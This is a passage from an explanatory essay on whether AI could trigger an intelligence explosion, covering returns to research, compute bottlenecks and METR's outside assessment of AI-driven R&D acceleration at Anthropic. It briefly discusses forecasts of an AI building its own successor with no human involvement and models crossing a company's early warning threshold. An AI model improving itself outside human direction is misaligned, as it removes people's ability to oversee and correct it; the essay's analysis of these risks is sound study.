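Ord makes the same point about time horizons, a widely used measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. It could still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something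 new. An infinite time horizon would also not necessarily shorten the generation time, because the measure does not include how fast a system works.

Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 contained a mathematical singularity at the event horizon and another at the centre. They took decades to establish that only the first was an artefact of the coordinates.

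### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of a mathematical singularity is the 1960 population model that Thorstad cited against the singularity hypothesis. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The growth exponent is about 2, so each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate. The formula divides by zero in late 2026. The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

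The team explained its curve by assuming that a larger human population would be better at keeping its members alive, because people can communicate and cooperate, whereas animals compete for food and space as their numbers grow. The curve was typically within about 7 per cent of the historical estimates. The predicted date also seemed stable. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

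The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, roughly halfway to the date. It fell behind soon afterwards. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*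 that by the end of 2025 the formula had the population doubling every six months.

The mechanism behind the forecast failed long before population totals showed it. Cohen dates the peak in the population growth rate to the early 1960s, only a few years after the forecast. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine and sanitation had kept more children alive, and parents responded by having fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

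Even a close fit did not settle the date. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and notes that it also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent and a mathematical singularity around 2100.

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restart the old feedback loop between population and technology, because money could buy more researchers. An AI company can run more copies of a system regardless of the birth rate. But the copies still need chips and power, and ideas may still get harder to find.

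### How early could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues estimated how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, ideas arrive at random times, but more often as capability grows, and each one multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Randomness changes when the mathematical singularity happens, but whether it happens still depends on the returns ratio being above 1.

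They made the test as easy as they could. The observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much the rate would rise with each idea if progress were accelerating. The observer then decides once between steady and accelerating growth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, whichever is true. The table uses their illustrative values of λ and β and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

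| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% gain | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold gain | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in small steps, the observer has most of the remaining time left. If it comes in large ones, the warning arrives only weeks or days before the end. For small ideas, the number needed is approximately

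n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. If ideas are an eighth of the size, the observer needs four times as many. But they arrive about eight times as often, so the decision takes about half as long. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the size of an idea in the model has no direct counterpart that researchers can measure.

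A real observer would not know the initial rate and would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. Counting ideas is also difficult. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, and a day later withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

Even for an observer who knew every parameter, uncertainty about the date would shrink only in proportion to the time left. If each idea doubles capability, the average time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed twelve months to respond, and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, would have to start while capability still took at least 5.6 months to double. In the illustration, the doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would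 already be too late to have that chance.

Uncertainty about λ and β makes the date even harder to predict. If the returns ratio is above 1 but may be only just above it, the mathematical singularity is certain to come but could be extremely far away, and Li and colleagues show that the average waiting time is infinite. They stress that none of their dates are forecasts. Their model leaves out shortages of compute and data and assumes the growth exponent never changes.

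The last assumption matters most for anyone watching for an explosion, because a mathematical singularity depends on the whole future course of f(A) and of the generation times, and measured acceleration covers only the past. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability never reaches infinity. Ord therefore treats a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching how the exponent changes and how far generation times could fall. In 1960 von Foerster had nearly two thousand years of data showing that population growth was accelerating, but the growth rate peaked within a few years.

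## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Software improvement can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the returns ratio is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles efficiency. Thorstad's fishing pond argument, that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, is a reason to expect a low ratio. Economists have measured how fast this happens in many industries, but for AI software the data are poor and the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

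### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known measurements are those of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split the growth of a technology into two factors:

Growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising salaries don't look like extra research. It then checks whether each researcher still produces as much growth as before.

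The economists found that the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, the figure Thorstad cited against Bostrom's model. Chip density grew at about the same rate throughout, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much growth. Research productivity also fell in other industries and within individual firms. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

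The decline in research productivity depends partly on how it is measured. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If we instead count the transistors that each researcher adds to a chip, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because each doubling added about three million times as many transistors with 18 times as many researchers.

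The returns ratio is what matters for an intelligence explosion, so neither yardstick is quite right. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, a ratio of about 5. (When research grows steadily, the cumulative total grows about as fast as the yearly amount, so either can be used.) If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress would have accelerated despite diminishing returns. Progress didn't accelerate because people designed the chips, and the number of people doing so grew slowly.

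The same calculation for the US economy gives a ratio below one half, since overall productivity grew only a few-fold while research effort grew 23-fold. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only one of the two ratios would stop a loop, so we can't predict whether a loop would continue from that trend alone.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument against Kurzweil in 2011. They argued that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They called this the "complexity brake" in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen concluded that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. He listed two other routes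 to human-level software, duplicating a brain or building an equivalent from scratch.

The brake did slow neuroscience, but the AI systems of the 2020s took the third route, which did not depend on advances in neuroscience. Diminishing returns in one line of research are weak evidence that a whole field will slow down if researchers can switch to another line, though there may not always be one.

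### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually estimate the ratio for AI by comparing two growth rates, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. If algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew, returns were strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Both rates are hard to measure. Algorithmic progress can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from the improvement that can't be attributed to extra compute, and AI companies publish little about their research inputs.

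In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho fitted equations like Jones's to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors keep public records of the changes they test. They estimated Stockfish's ratio at about 0.8, a little too low to sustain an explosion. The data for other software were sparser, and the margins of error were much wider.

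Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluding that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Forethought's later simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The loop dies out at the bottom of that range and is very explosive at the top.

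The most detailed estimate of 2026 is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow one improvement around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort makes the software better still. Acceleration sustains itself if

returns ratio × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

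The estimate of the returns ratio assumes that software efficiency, research staff and the compute used for experiments have each tripled every year. Efficiency has therefore doubled once for each doubling of staff and compute, which gives a ratio of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a model's capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles, or 6.5 points when it grows by a factor of e (2.72). One extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the loop to sustain itself.

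Hardly any data exist on how much an ECI point adds to productivity. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent.

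With these numbers, a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.56 per cent improvement. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, each fission sets off about half of another, so the reaction dies out. Even so, the loop would multiply the effect of any improvement that people made themselves by about 2.3 (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² and so on).

The 9 per cent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate and because that gain applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself, which is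 at the low end of the 5-to-10-fold shortfall that Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

But the threshold may also be too high. The table applies the same formula to other published estimates of software progress, with the same assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns ratio | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
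|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value used above) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough to sustain the loop. If labour's share reduces the gain to 3 per cent, the loop is not self-sustaining in any row of the table. The existing data therefore suggest that the loop was too weak in mid-2026, but the margin is too small to rely on.

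AI's contribution to research may not stay that weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect each step in capability to add more to research than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, the returns ratio has fallen, unless growth in software efficiency has sped up to match.

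The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. Using an economic model of the loop in which AI improves AI, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

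A rising price per unit is hard to interpret, though. On a scale like the ECI, every point takes about 17 per cent more compute or software efficiency than the last, so later points cost more even if research is as productive as ever. The history of chips also shows that ideas can get much harder to find while the returns ratio stays well above 1. Garicano and Imas give a reason to lower the odds of an explosion, but a rising cost alone does not show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

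### A million researchers in a queue

All these estimates come from years in which AI companies added both people and chips. In a software explosion, only the research labour would grow. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers with only enough chips for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Experiments already use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

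Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Here the strength of the bottleneck depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent. When σ is high, the laboratory can easily replace experiments with thought, but when σ is close to zero, it needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

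A standard formula for combining the two inputs, with equal weights, is

Research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments. Both start at 1, and the table shows how output changes when only labour increases.

| Research labour | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | Borderline (σ = 1) | Poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
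| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 2 times |

If labour substitutes poorly for chips, even an infinite number of researchers could only double output, so a software explosion on fixed chips would be impossible whatever the returns ratio. In the borderline case, output has no ceiling but grows only with the square root of labour, so a returns ratio of 1.2, measured while labour and chips grew together, would work like one of 0.6. If labour substitutes easily for chips, research can eventually rely almost entirely on labour, and whether an explosion happens depends on the returns ratio.

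In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that an explosion needs both easy substitution of labour for compute and improvement that outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative price of labour and compute at AI companies. Their estimates implied that labour replaces compute easily in their baseline model but poorly in their "frontier experiments" model.

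The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company's research compute and the compute needed to train its largest model both grow 100-fold. If small experiments are good enough, the company can now run 100 times as many. But if ideas have to be tested in models close to the largest size, the company can run no more experiments than before. Choosing between the two economic models therefore depends on how AI research works, which company-level data on wages and chip prices cannot easily settle.

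Some evidence supports the pessimistic model. In the estimates of yearly progress above, software efficiency grew 2.5-fold for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Doubling compute to 20 then raises capability to 400. In this model, once algorithm quality exceeds compute, better methods from automated researchers would not raise capability until developers had more chips.

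Even with unlimited chips, some research would have to happen in sequence, because one result determines the next question. Epoch AI's analysis of parallelisation adds this limit to the usual model and finds that it could delay a singularity. The analysis supports Sandberg's suspicion that extra staff could not speed research up much, although automated researchers would finish a sequence sooner if they thought faster than people.

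More chips would shorten the queue, and better AI could help pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, combines the research loop with an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. Together, the two loops can produce explosive growth even when neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can work inside a single company, whose revenue buys chips long before AI visibly affects national output. But this loop can run only as fast as factories and power stations can be built.

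### Why the queue might not matter

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI did well in mathematics because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring areas. He also thinks AI research contains just as many easy discoveries for a system with those strengths.

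Patel's argument rests on feedback. Wherever developers could check answers automatically and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Results in AI research can also be checked, because a new method either improves a model or does not. Patel reckons that AI works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so once it matches the best human researchers, each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. These researchers would also build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the practice tasks on which later models learn.

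This is a good argument that AI can become an excellent researcher, but a weaker one that such a researcher would no longer have to wait for experiments. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new pre-training method may require a large training run. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the stages of AI development in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Agents can use little computation to try thousands of variations in the prompts a model receives, or in the software that lets it use tools. Pre-training is harder for them, because feedback is slow and it takes a lot of computation to find out whether a change will work at scale.

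If AI improves only the easy parts, Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies, and progress may speed up only until the other parts make up most of the work. The easy parts can also have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

Defenders of the explosion can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. A good scientist drops hopeless ideas before testing them, designs tests that answer several questions at once, and learns more from a small model than a weaker scientist would from a large one. In the example with poor substitution, the ceiling is twice the output the available experiments originally supported. If automated researchers learn ten times as much from each experiment, the ceiling rises tenfold, just as it would with ten times the chips. Better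 software also allows more experiments, since the same chips can train more models of a given ability.

Both effects are plausible, but a one-off improvement in judgement would raise the limit on progress only once. For an intelligence explosion to continue, each generation of AI would have to learn more from each experiment than the last, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The savings from better software help only if experiments on models of today's ability show what will work in the next, larger ones. Past progress has differed between small and large models, which is a reason to doubt that such experiments will show this.

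### The experiment that would separate the two views

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. An AI company could randomly vary how much labour and compute each of its teams gets, then measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. They also suggest an even cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

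The survey would probably not settle much, because few managers could tell the two cases apart by intuition. In the table above, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 1.5 if substitution is easy and by 1.3 if it is poor. The difference is obvious only with far more labour. With 100 times the labour and the same chips, output would rise about 30-fold in the first case and barely twofold in the second. No company could hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on one research problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

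The result would be weak evidence unless the company then tested the improvements in a large model, because agents can easily accumulate gains that disappear at scale. It would also leave the returns ratio unknown. To estimate that ratio, outsiders would need to know how much compute has been used to train models since 2024 and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on AI labour for research.

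## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Some leaders of AI companies have said that the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "We have entered the Singularity" in January 2026. He was replying to a software founder who had done more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years.

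Altman and Musk used the word "singularity" in different senses. Altman borrowed Vinge's metaphor but did not mean that the future had become unpredictable, since in the same essay he forecast what AI would be able to do in 2026 and 2027. He was describing a feedback loop in which AI tools already helped researchers to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Musk's post fits the school of accelerating change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is closest to Good, but he was making a forecast. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

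Yann LeCun, the best-known dissenter, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, improving language models will not produce a superintelligence. But a language model that could never match a person might still help people build the next one faster, so his objection does not settle whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

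### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For a long time, outsiders had to rely on AI companies' own accounts of how much AI was helping with their work. The first detailed outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, the Berkeley non-profit that measures time horizons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

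METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the METR team agreed on a doubling.

The public part of the evidence is a benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A straight line on this index already reflects exponential growth in compute and software efficiency, so an upward bend means progress faster than that.

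One acceleration in the trend does not show that progress will keep accelerating, because a single large jump can raise the average slope of a short series. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes such a jump between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Converting the rise in ECI into time horizons gives almost three doublings, from about 12 hours to 87. METR also had data on later, unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that those data made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-time jump.

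METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. The table shows what that guess implies if it means a share of the extra speed.

| Total pace (before October 2025 = 1) | Pace without the extra help from AI | Factor by which that help speeds up progress |
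|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

AI's share was probably smaller at the start. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement that the advances behind Mythos Preview came without significant help from AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

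People still direct the work. Another researcher said the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tries far more of them with AI. METR found that AI could not yet do major work entirely on its own in the most important stages of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life". This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense of AI helping people to improve AI. News reports such as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reserve the term for a system that designs its successor alone, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that such a system exists.

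The pace of AI development could also double even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, whose central numbers are well below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, calculated that feedback would still multiply the effect of human improvements by about 2.3. In that case, progress would settle at the higher speed and stop accelerating, unless each new generation of AI strengthened the loop.

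METR also looked for signs of a slowdown and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. That counts against the fear that a shortage of chips would soon hold back automated researchers. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

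### How firm is the figure?

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

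Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would increase the danger by helping competitors go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks. His argument is reasonable if the hidden evidence would show competitors how to achieve the same speed-up. It is weaker for summary figures, such as AI's share of the progress in each stage of training, because competitors could learn little from them about how to do so.

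The arrangement had other weak points, most of which METR disclosed. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

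An earlier episode suggests that the public versions of such documents can mislead. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed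 the company's early warning threshold.

The benchmark result itself depends on which models go into the calculation and how the analyst treats the difficulty of the tasks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including new unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's document on its model Haiku 5.5, without the newest of those models | 1.7 times |
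| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the method, even though most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is overstated.

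All the estimates come from tasks that a computer can grade, with or without the help of a language model. Developers can train AI on such tasks more easily than on messy ones, so progress there may overstate progress elsewhere. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's reasons for thinking that it might have underestimated the acceleration, chiefly that AI may take over more research tasks and speed up development again. The public data alone give a range from 1.1 to 2.9, which fits both an almost unchanged pace and a near tripling. Much of METR's confidence in a doubling therefore comes from evidence that it could not publish.

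### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff give far higher estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI seems to speed developers up. But those data are unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI, which left the researchers without a fair comparison group. In May, METR (2026)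 reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work that goes into a better model, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to an earlier stage, when AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. The essay therefore estimates that AI made overall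 progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

The companies' automation figures need the same caution. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But if programming takes up a fifth of a team's time and AI removes 80 per cent of that fifth, the team's work still takes 84 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. People may also have to spend longer checking the code.

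A more ambitious measure, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. For comparison, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported on an August 2025 survey in which 132 of the company's engineers said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones. The two figures measure different things. Both come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings for the newer one.

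OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Kirgis and colleagues published an independent test in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the outcome fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI has taken over much of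 the work of running experiments but people still decide which experiments are worth doing and how to interpret the results.

### Why the public record shows less

Epoch AI's public index shows no clear acceleration in 2026. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. The difference is small enough to be chance. Ramez Naam argued in his September 2026 essay that an intelligence explosion should be visible by now and is not. He estimated that the loop has a fifth to a tenth of the strength needed for one, and he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

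Epoch did find an earlier acceleration. In its analysis, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR coincidentally measured the same 1.9-fold change at Anthropic from October 2025, but the two changes happened at different times. Epoch's faster period is roughly the slow period in METR's comparison.

One reason for the difference is that METR could see unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it rather than by its launch. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the released models alone could still support a case for a step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the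 companies also run their models with vastly more compute than the public can.

A delay between internal use and public release would hide an acceleration only temporarily. If the public gets each model six months after the staff do, an acceleration that began in October 2025 should start to appear in public scores in April 2026. By September 2026, there would be only five months of these releases, too few to distinguish an acceleration from normal variation. If the delay stays the same, releases in 2027 should show the acceleration clearly. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, public scores could keep rising at the same rate while progress inside the companies speeds up.

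Another reason is that Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR studied a single company. If the leader's models gain 14 points a year and a rival 10 points behind doubles its pace from 10 points a year to 20, the best score still rises by 14 points a year for another 20 months, until the rival takes the lead. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers could partly reflect this.

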